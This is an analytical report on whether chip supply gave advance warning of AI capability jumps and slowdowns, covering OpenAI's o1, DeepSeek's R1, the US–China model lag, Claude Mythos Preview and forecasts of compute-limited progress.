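The reasoning line was also higher than the non-reasoning line on the day o1-mini came out, at 137.3 compared with 132.6, a difference of about nine months of progress at the older rate. The full o1 was about 8 points above the non-reasoning line, or 16 months ahead, and well outside the 90% range Epoch calculates for the next model on that line. At the older rate, the record would have reached about 144 by June 2026 instead of 162.5.

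A straight line through a dozen points can mislead, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves. The researchers fitted each curve to early data, checked how well it predicted later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Two separate lines predicted best overall on three of the four measures, namely the ECI, the METR time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

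On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, with no sign of a speed-up. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so progress on other tasks may have sped up less.

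The date of the speed-up is also somewhat uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, but that early date is probably an effect of the method. The two lines in the newer analysis, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024, so a method that makes the lines meet at the break will give a date before o1 even if nothing changed until September.

### Whether chips gave any warning

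Chip supply showed no departure from trend that would have predicted o1's release in September 2024. The H100 surge of 2023 had already slowed, and the larger models that followed the surge came out after o1 and scored lower. The gain came from a training method that OpenAI developed in private, so outsiders could not have seen it in permits, orders or sales reports.

The best reply is that the chips bought in 2023 and 2024 made it practical to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. This training takes a lot of computing power because the model has to write many attempts, and producing long answers for customers takes more. OpenAI's computing power nearly quadrupled during 2024. On this view, o1 drew on a hardware overhang, because OpenAI found a better use for chips that were already running.

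Popst argued in an Alignment Forum comment that the speed-up as a whole may be temporary, because labs are scaling up compute-heavy methods from very low levels. A lab that gives 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can raise that amount almost a hundredfold without buying more chips. After that, its reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as its stock of chips. The index shows no such slowdown yet. The reasoning trend held for 21 months up to Claude Fable 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 was above it in November 2026.

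The overhang argument is weaker for training than for use. Epoch's estimates for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, discussed below, imply that the reinforcement learning behind its first major reasoning model took about 3% of the computing power that had trained GPT-4. OpenAI could have paid for a run of that size in 2022. But it surely spent much more finding out that the method worked, and it needed many chips to offer o1 to millions of customers. The newer chips therefore probably helped it turn the method into a product.

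Even if the overhang was real, it would not have helped a forecaster, because the size of the compute stock did not show when a lab would find a better use for it. Someone who took Nvidia's November 2023 revenue report as the signal would have had ten months' warning before o1-preview but would have expected a larger model instead of a new method, so the jump counts as a miss.

### DeepSeek's R1

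DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after o1-preview and five weeks after the full o1. R1 scored 139.7, about four points above o1-preview and three below o1. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 US export limits, and the US government banned its sale to China in October 2023.

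R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, which the company had released 25 days earlier. According to DeepSeek, the V3 run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or less than two months. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek pointed out, as well as salaries, chip purchases and the later reinforcement learning that produced R1. At OpenAI, experiments took more of the 2024 research budget than final runs did. If DeepSeek worked similarly, it spent several times the published figure.

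Estimates of training compute have the same gap, but they allow models to be compared. Epoch AI estimates how many operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, a developer used to train each model.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 |

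Going from V3 to R1 took about 18% more computing power and raised the score by 6.6 points, roughly a year of progress at the older rate. The 90% ranges of the two scores do not overlap. Because R1 starts from V3, comparing the two is about as close to a controlled test of the new method as the public record offers. Grok 3 scored about the same as R1 with nearly 90 times the computing power, although Epoch is less sure of its estimate for Grok 3.

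DeepSeek also benefited from following OpenAI. It knew from o1 that a model could learn to reason this way, so it could avoid some of the failed attempts that OpenAI must have made.

### A tenth of the chips

R1 was one model from one company and may have been an exception. China as a whole is a broader test of how tightly chips limit capability, because export controls have kept its supply small for several years. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

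The largest Chinese sites are small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks its construction with satellite images, partly by checking whether the cooling tower fans are turning. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. By August 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than xAI had installed in Memphis in 2024. Epoch expects it to have about 141,000 in early 2028.

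Huawei is unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Its chips are also used mainly to run models for users. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia and has no current plans to train on them, TechNode (2026) reports. Epoch's figures for Horinger imply that one of these chips equals about half an H100, so the order would roughly match the current computing power of the whole Horinger site. Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

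The 10% figure probably understates what Chinese companies can use. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which export rules generally allow. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude these chips.

### Five months behind

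If capability depended only on the national compute stock, China would be far behind. The United States has about seven times China's share of the world's stock, which has grown about 3.3× a year. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 20 months.

The measured lag is much shorter, averaging seven months from 2023 to about December 2025, when Epoch's figures end. Every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in that period was American. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese ECI score and counts the time since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

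The next table applies the same rule to Epoch's September 2026 scores.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First US model more than a point ahead | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3-pro, June 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
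| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

The lag grows between Chinese releases, so its daily average is higher than these figures suggest. That average was about five months from R1's release to mid-August 2026. It rose from about four months in 2025 to about six in 2026, which could mean that scarce chips are starting to matter more, but Kimi K3 then narrowed the lag again.

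Estimates of the lag depend somewhat on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that because models come out in steps, a trailing model can be compared with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line. For Kimi K3, these methods give lags of 4.4, 5.3 and 5.1 months, respectively. Most of the leading Chinese companies develop open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference in the same comparison was 8 points, or nearly seven months at the trend rate.

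The measured lag between Chinese and US models is longer on tests that developers cannot prepare for. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, included some non-public benchmarks when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had put it level with models only two months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

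Epoch AI acknowledges that developers of open-weight models may tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the ECI understate the lag. But both CAISI and the ECI place V4 Pro close to GPT-5. CAISI's lag is longer partly because it evaluated V4 Pro, which the ECI already ranked below GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model from June 2026 matched one that OpenAI had released six months earlier.

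Some observers think the lag has nearly gone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The ECI puts those two models level, but Claude Fable 5 was already five points above both.

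More recent evidence suggests the lag has grown again. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

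Even a nine-month lag is less than half the 20 months that the chip shares would imply, so anyone who used those shares to predict China's position would have overestimated its lag. The comparison has weaknesses, since a country's chip stock differs from what its best lab can use, and American data centres also serve customers in other countries. A Chinese lab can also learn from published methods and from the answers of American models, so a short lag does not prove that it could have reached the same level first with so few chips.

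### How much computing power new methods need

Chips may still limit who discovers new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this by estimating the computing power used to develop 36 past advances in pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of text. Developers had used these advances in Meta's Llama 3, in DeepSeek-V3 or in their predecessors. For each advance, Barnett read the original paper and estimated the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware that ran them.

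The requirements were often tiny. The Google team that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, ran its experiments on one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 advances needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways to get a mathematically identical result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

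Barnett then asked how many of the advances researchers could have made under a compute cap, a legal limit on a developer's computing power. A cap at either the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. He concluded that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls would probably not slow it in rival countries either.

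Barnett also found that, among advances that needed significant computation, the number of operations rose about 2.5× a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1×. Some of this growth probably comes from researchers using the chips they have, since the papers with more hardware also used more operations. If the trends continue to 2028, the median advance will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the computation behind R1. Barnett thinks a cap at that level could slow progress, but Chinese labs already have far more.

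Several gaps in the data make the requirements look lower than they were. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and often the later runs that showed a method still worked at full scale. Closed labs such as OpenAI publish too little for Barnett to include, and he left out post-training, the stage at which OpenAI and DeepSeek taught their models to reason. On the other hand, researchers under a real cap would waste less, so some of the advances he counts as lost might have survived.

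The count also treats every advance as equal. If the half that needed the most computing power brought most of the gains, a cap would hurt much more than one would expect from the count. Barnett leaves the question of whether it did to future work. The other half is hard to track through chip supply, because eight H100s fit in a single server and cost about $250,000 in 2023, an order far too small to show up in any public estimate of sales.

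## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a jump above the trend

The gains in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 came from a training method whose final run needed few chips. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, seems to have gained more from its size, so it should have been easier to predict from chip supply.

Anthropic thought a wide release too risky, so it gave access to the model only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Its staff had used an early version since 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model.

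### How large the jump was

Anthropic tracks its models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses Epoch AI's formula but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, Anthropic's best models had followed a straight line that rose about 13.6 points a year. In its later system card for Opus 4.7, the company put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that line:

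5.8 ÷ 13.6 × 12 ≈ 5 months ahead

Anthropic also fitted two lines, one before a chosen break and one after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5 and 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6. The 4.3 figure is fragile because the later line rests on little more than two models released two months apart, so an error of two points in the gap between their scores would change its slope by about 12 points a year. Mythos Preview's score is also unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

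Larger figures measure total progress since Opus 4.6, not the lead over the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gets its title by multiplying the two months since Opus 4.6 by the ratio of 4.3. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also estimated about eight months of progress, in comments on Greenblatt (2026), *My picture of the present in AI*. He counted about six months from the benchmarks and added the rest for gains that benchmarks miss. Two months of progress were expected in that time, so eight months puts the model about six months ahead of the trend.

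Two groups made estimates for cybersecurity alone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis from May 2026, fitted a trend to each of several cybersecurity tests and pooled the results. It also estimated the model's score on the public ECI, where Epoch lists none.

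| Estimate | Compared with | Months ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Anthropic's earlier models | 5 | wide, not given in months |
| Public ECI, estimated | best models of all companies | 1 to 2 | −1 to 4.5 |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | trend since early 2025 | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| Pooled cybersecurity tests | each test's own trend | 0.75 | 2.6 at the 90th percentile |

### Why the estimates disagree

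Whether Mythos Preview was above the trend in general capability depends on whose earlier models set the trend. The next table compares Anthropic's main models with Epoch AI's trend line for the best reasoning models from any company. The row for Mythos Preview uses the estimates in *How good is Mythos?*.

| Model | Released | ECI | Epoch's line that day | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | 147.1 | 3 months behind |
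| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | 150.0 | 5 months behind |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 152.1 | 4 months behind |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | 4 months behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | 2 months behind |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 160.4–161.5 | 159.5 | 1 to 2 months ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | 3 months behind |
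| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 161.5 | 3 months behind |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | half a month ahead |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | 2 months behind |

The five models before Mythos Preview were on average 4.3 points below the industry's trend. A model 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend should therefore be about 1.5 points above the industry's, or a little over a month ahead. This calculation mixes points from two versions of the index, so it is only a rough check, but it agrees well with the separate estimate.

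Even that small lead depends on the date used for Mythos Preview. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models by general availability and Mythos Preview by its announcement. A model that scored 161 and reached the public on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, would have been almost a month behind the trend line. Mythos Preview was therefore hardly a capability jump on the industry-wide index, and the memory boom's one hit as an advance warning depends mainly on Claude Fable 5.2.

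The two cybersecurity estimates differ because they used different tests and, in some cases, different versions of the model. Microsoft, for example, tested an early internal version, which Epoch AI found to be very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Scores on many of the older tests were also near the maximum, so those tests could not separate strong models from very strong ones. By June, researchers had published harder tests, and Mythos Preview did far better than its rivals on some of them.

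Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the CyberGym test and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly on trend. *How good is Mythos?* treats this as the best evidence against a large jump, but Epoch suspects that the test is essentially saturated. Pooling by the median also gives little weight to a few very large gains. Epoch's seven-month estimate is therefore the better one for the released version, though its interval is wide and it covers only one field. GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead on the same index.

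### Size, catching up and better methods

Most of the evidence suggests that the jump came from the model's size. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi estimates that the new generation is roughly five times the size of the previous one, with a price per token about five times as high. He thinks Anthropic learned how to train a model of that size usefully, and that Mythos Preview gained from its size as well as from the usual progress over time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information about a new tier of Anthropic models, larger than Opus.

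Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ operations to train the model, about three times Epoch's estimate for Grok 3. Vladimir Nesov reached a similar figure in the same discussion by starting from the hardware. He assumed that a leading AI company had one or two gigawatts in late 2025 and could spare 300 megawatts for one run. That would power about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40% utilisation for three months:

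4 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations

Nesov also explained why so much computation calls for a bigger model. Large models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. He takes about 120 training tokens per active parameter as efficient. Training costs roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters needs 144 trillion tokens and

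6 × 1.2 trillion × 144 trillion ≈ 10²⁷ operations

He thinks Mythos Preview and a model OpenAI was developing at the same time were plausibly the first models big enough to use that much computation. A smaller model trained for just as long would have wasted part of it.

According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the long-run industry trend in training compute predicts roughly 10²⁷ operations. If the guess is right, the largest training runs were growing in line with the trend, and Anthropic's position relative to its competitors changed.

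The technology writer Ramez Naam argued for this reading. Zvi reports that Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and concluded that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, with no acceleration in the field as a whole. Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion was meaningful. Zvi accepts it but thinks new Claude models should be compared with earlier ones, because Claude models have lasting weaknesses on the ECI and one that stops underperforming has broken Claude's trend. Naam's comparison is the useful one for someone tracking the world's chip supply, since total supply bears on the best model from any company.

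Anthropic says the gains it can identify are "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It interviewed the people involved, who had worked with older and weaker models. It gave outside reviewers more detail but published none of it, so the public cannot check the main evidence.

Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, Anthropic estimated that this gain would less than double the pace of overall progress, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply a power of about 0.19, because 40^0.19 ≈ 2. A fourfold productivity gain would then speed up progress by 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3 times. Greenblatt estimates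 about 1.75 times for the same gain. Under either estimate, Mythos Preview could speed up work only on later models.

Claude Opus 4.7 gives some independent support. Anthropic released it on 16 April, nine days after Mythos Preview, and acknowledged that it was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). On Anthropic's index, it was about one point above the old trend line, well within the usual error. If AI assistance had sped up all of the company's research, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this result as confirmation that Mythos Preview improved because of its size. But the same pattern would have appeared if the improvement came from a new method that arrived too late for Opus 4.7 or works only in large models.

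### What the compute deals gave away

Anthropic and its suppliers announce their large computing contracts on their websites. Four of these announcements came before April 2026.

| Announced | Capacity | When available | Time to 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | Amazon's Project Rainier: hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips | running by October 2025 | 16 months |
| 23 October 2025 | Google: up to 1 million TPUs, over a gigawatt | 2026 | 5.5 months |
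| 12 November 2025 | Fluidstack: $50 billion for data centres in Texas and New York | during 2026 | 5 months |
| 18 November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia: $30 billion of cloud computing, up to a gigawatt | no date | 4.5 months |

Of these, only Project Rainier was ready in time to train Mythos Preview. A three-month run on chips switched on in January 2026 could not have finished before Anthropic's staff got the model on 24 February. Amazon said on 29 October 2025 that Rainier was running with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. On Nesov's assumptions about speed and utilisation, that many chips would complete 10²⁷ operations in a little over six weeks, and there were 17 weeks between Amazon's announcement and 24 February. The dates fit well with Anthropic having used Rainier for this model, but they do not prove it.

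An outsider therefore had 16 months' notice that Anthropic would be able to train a much larger model. From late October 2025, they could also have estimated how much computation Anthropic would have available.

The model's release date was much harder to predict. Training on Rainier could have taken three to nine months, followed by post-training and testing, so Anthropic could have released a larger model at almost any time from early 2026 to the autumn. The size of the gain was no easier to predict. Greenblatt believes he would have expected five to nine months of progress over Opus 4.6 before the release, which would have been about right, but he did not write the forecast down.

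Rainier was also in line with Anthropic's usual growth. Amazon had promised a cluster with more than five times the computing power used to train Anthropic's models of late 2024. Anthropic's computing power usually grows 4× a year, so a fivefold rise takes about 14 months. The cluster was a reason to expect a better model, but not a jump above the trend.

The deals of late 2025 probably mattered more for selling the model than for training it. In April 2026 Anthropic already had more demand for Claude than it could serve, and Zvi expected a general release of Mythos Preview to overwhelm Anthropic's servers until the new capacity arrived. Nesov thinks Anthropic designed the model to run on TPUv7, the newest of the Google chips, which can be linked in large groups with enough memory for it. The public first got a model of this tier on 9 June, seven and a half months after the Google deal. That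 release fits the timing of the deal better than the April announcement does, although cybersecurity concerns also delayed it.

### Whether later models kept the jump

Anthropic kept the level that Mythos Preview had reached, but its next models did not improve at the same pace. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the next model, released on 9 June, came in two configurations: Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 for selected partners. Fable 5 scored one to two points above the estimates for Mythos Preview, slightly less than the trend would have added in two months.

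Fable 5 was still about five points above the trend of Anthropic's older models, so the larger tier had a lasting advantage. The Opus series stayed on its old path until July, when Claude Opus 5 came within a point of Fable 5 on the ECI, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model judged it no more capable overall. The industry as a whole slowed down. On 1 September Fable 5 still held the record, and Epoch AI's trend line had moved more than two months past it.

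Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set another record in the autumn with a score of 174, above what the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Epoch's September trend line, extended to 9 November, gives 167.9, with a 90% interval that reaches 173.9, so Fable 5.2 was at the very top of the expected range. Epoch's change of method that month may account for about a point of the difference.

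This time, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), although neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees on real work tasks. Two companies reaching the same level within weeks is better evidence of an industry-wide jump than anything that happened in April.

The larger tier had also become much cheaper. Zvi reported that Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 and $40. The capacity that arrived during 2026 may explain some of the fall.

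Fable 5.2 appeared twelve and a half months after the Google deal, late enough for Anthropic to have trained it on the new TPUs. But Google and Anthropic had said the TPUs would arrive throughout 2026, and new computing power worldwide had kept growing at about 2.5× a year, so the public supply figures gave no indication of the November timing.

The supply figures have since departed from trend. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom doubled the computing power of the TPUs it shipped in a single quarter. Chips sold in the third quarter of 2026 should be running by about March 2027 at the latest. If training takes nine months, with some time after that for post-training and tests, any jump signaled by this increase would have to appear by early 2028.

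## The forecast that scarce chips would slow AI, 2025–2026

Chip supply could also give advance warning of a slowdown in AI. A company that wants ten times as many chips may have to wait for a new data centre, power plant or fab, and its models may improve more slowly in the meantime. In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that this would happen soon. Enough of 2026 has passed to check part of that forecast.

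### Why bigger orders take longer

Epoch expected investors to be cautious, because nobody knows how much a far larger model would earn, and a thousandfold increase in computing power would cost at least a thousand times as much. It thought investors would pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting product earned, and only then pay for the next increase. Each wait would be longer than the last, because larger orders run into slower parts of the supply chain.

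| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice, enough for a training run of DeepSeek-V3's size. A $300 billion project might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips, but TSMC made only 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

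A straight line through the midpoints of the last five rows rises by about 1.15 years for every tenfold increase in investment. Epoch's best guess is about a year, although it mentions eight months when discussing the uncertainty in that guess.

Epoch estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2× a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expected OpenAI to reach that amount around 2035.

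Five years is a surprisingly long delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, which adds only 1.8 years to the lead time of a single order. The delay reaches five years because the waits add up. Suppose a company grows in rounds of 2.2×, each of which used to take a year, and waits for one round to pay off before ordering the next. Each round then takes about 0.34 years longer than the one before, and the total time for n rounds is roughly

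years = n + 0.17 × n²

A trillion dollars is 5.3 rounds away, so it takes about ten years instead of five. The same formula gives the path in between.

| Middle of | Steady growth of 2.2× a year | With longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| 2026 | $33 billion | $30 billion |
| 2028 | $160 billion | $84 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion | $190 billion |

After one year the two paths differ by only about 10%, so even a correct forecast would have been hard to confirm in 2026. The result also depends heavily on companies finishing one round before ordering the next. If the orders overlap, only the last lead time counts, and the trillion dollars arrives around 2032.

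Epoch listed several ways the slowdown could be milder. Investors might learn to judge returns before a product is on sale, for example from benchmarks that better reflect economic value. Builders might work faster, as xAI did with Colossus, or apply for permits before they have the money. Lead times might rise by only four months for each tenfold increase. Because the argument concerns a company's total computing power, a lab could also keep scaling up its training runs by 5× a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of that power. Epoch was still confident about the direction, and warned that a bottleneck it had missed could make the slowdown worse.

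Epoch AI reached a seemingly more optimistic conclusion in *AI in 2030*, a separate report commissioned by Google DeepMind. The institute examined the likely bottlenecks to larger training runs and judged each of them surmountable. Both conclusions can be right, because overcoming a bottleneck can still delay a company by years.

### From slower chips to slower progress

How much capability would suffer is a separate question. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, answered it for the time horizon, the length of task that a model can finish, which the AI testing organisation METR usually measures at 50% reliability. They assumed that it depends on effective training compute:

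time horizon = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute, A is a multiplier for better methods, and F is some smooth function. They also assumed that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which take computing power of their own, E. In the long run, this gives

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

where λ measures how much extra computing power helps the search for new methods and β how quickly new methods become harder to find. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a lab's research compute, then E and C grow at the same rate, and

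growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months while research compute also grew steadily. Both growth rates were constant, so γ must have been constant too. It follows that if research compute starts to double half as often, the time horizon will double every 14 months.

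Whitfill and his colleagues tested the claim about γ on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose developers used the same methods for models of different sizes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points once they allowed for differences in level between families and benchmarks. The figure rose to 95% after they corrected for the larger models having too little training text for their size. The gains seemed to level off somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not regard evidence from two families as decisive.

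They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, which stay close to the old pace until about 2028 and then slow. Models would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach the same milestone seven years later than on the old trend.

The harder milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven, starting in 2028. A milestone three doublings away in 2028 then comes 21 months late, and one six doublings away comes 42 months late.

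The forecast's main weakness is its assumption that only computing power limits the search for better methods. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods so fast that progress no longer depends on more chips. If researchers' labour also matters, the formula needs a term for it, and it gives the same delay only if growth in labour slows along with growth in computing power.

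Recent progress has also been faster than the formula predicts. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate up to 2025, so if OpenAI's computing power quadruples in a year, the time horizon should double about twice. The ECI's trend of 14 points a year, at roughly five points per doubling, is equivalent to 2.8 doublings. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that growth in computing power doesn't explain a sizeable part of the gain, which is probably due to reasoning methods.

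### Computing power in 2026

Worldwide, the slowdown began when the surge of 2023 ended, before Epoch's forecast. New capacity has since grown 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown in 2026, but they were not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had begun to ship its Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them by July.

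Spending by the leading labs sped up. Epoch AI had based its 2.2× figure on the rise in OpenAI's yearly spending on computing power, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

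Labs can outgrow the world's chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their computing power grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, their share reaches 80% within five years. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the world's stock. For them to keep growing 4× a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thought that was feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

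Investors were cautious for a time, as Epoch had expected. According to Patel, suppliers refused for about four months to sign deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. Anthropic ordered less than it thought it could use, for fear of bankruptcy. But then OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic's revenue shot up, and Anthropic had to look for chips at smaller cloud companies that it would once have avoided. In April, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that several leading labs feared they had bought too little compute, only months after talk of an AI bubble.

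Companies also started new rounds of spending before earlier ones had paid off. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and noted that some of it was for future capacity. Patel says part of Google's budget goes to deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029. Such overlapping orders would bring the delay closer to 1.8 years than to five.

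That pace may be hard to keep up. In June Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings or outside investors, who may want to see returns first.

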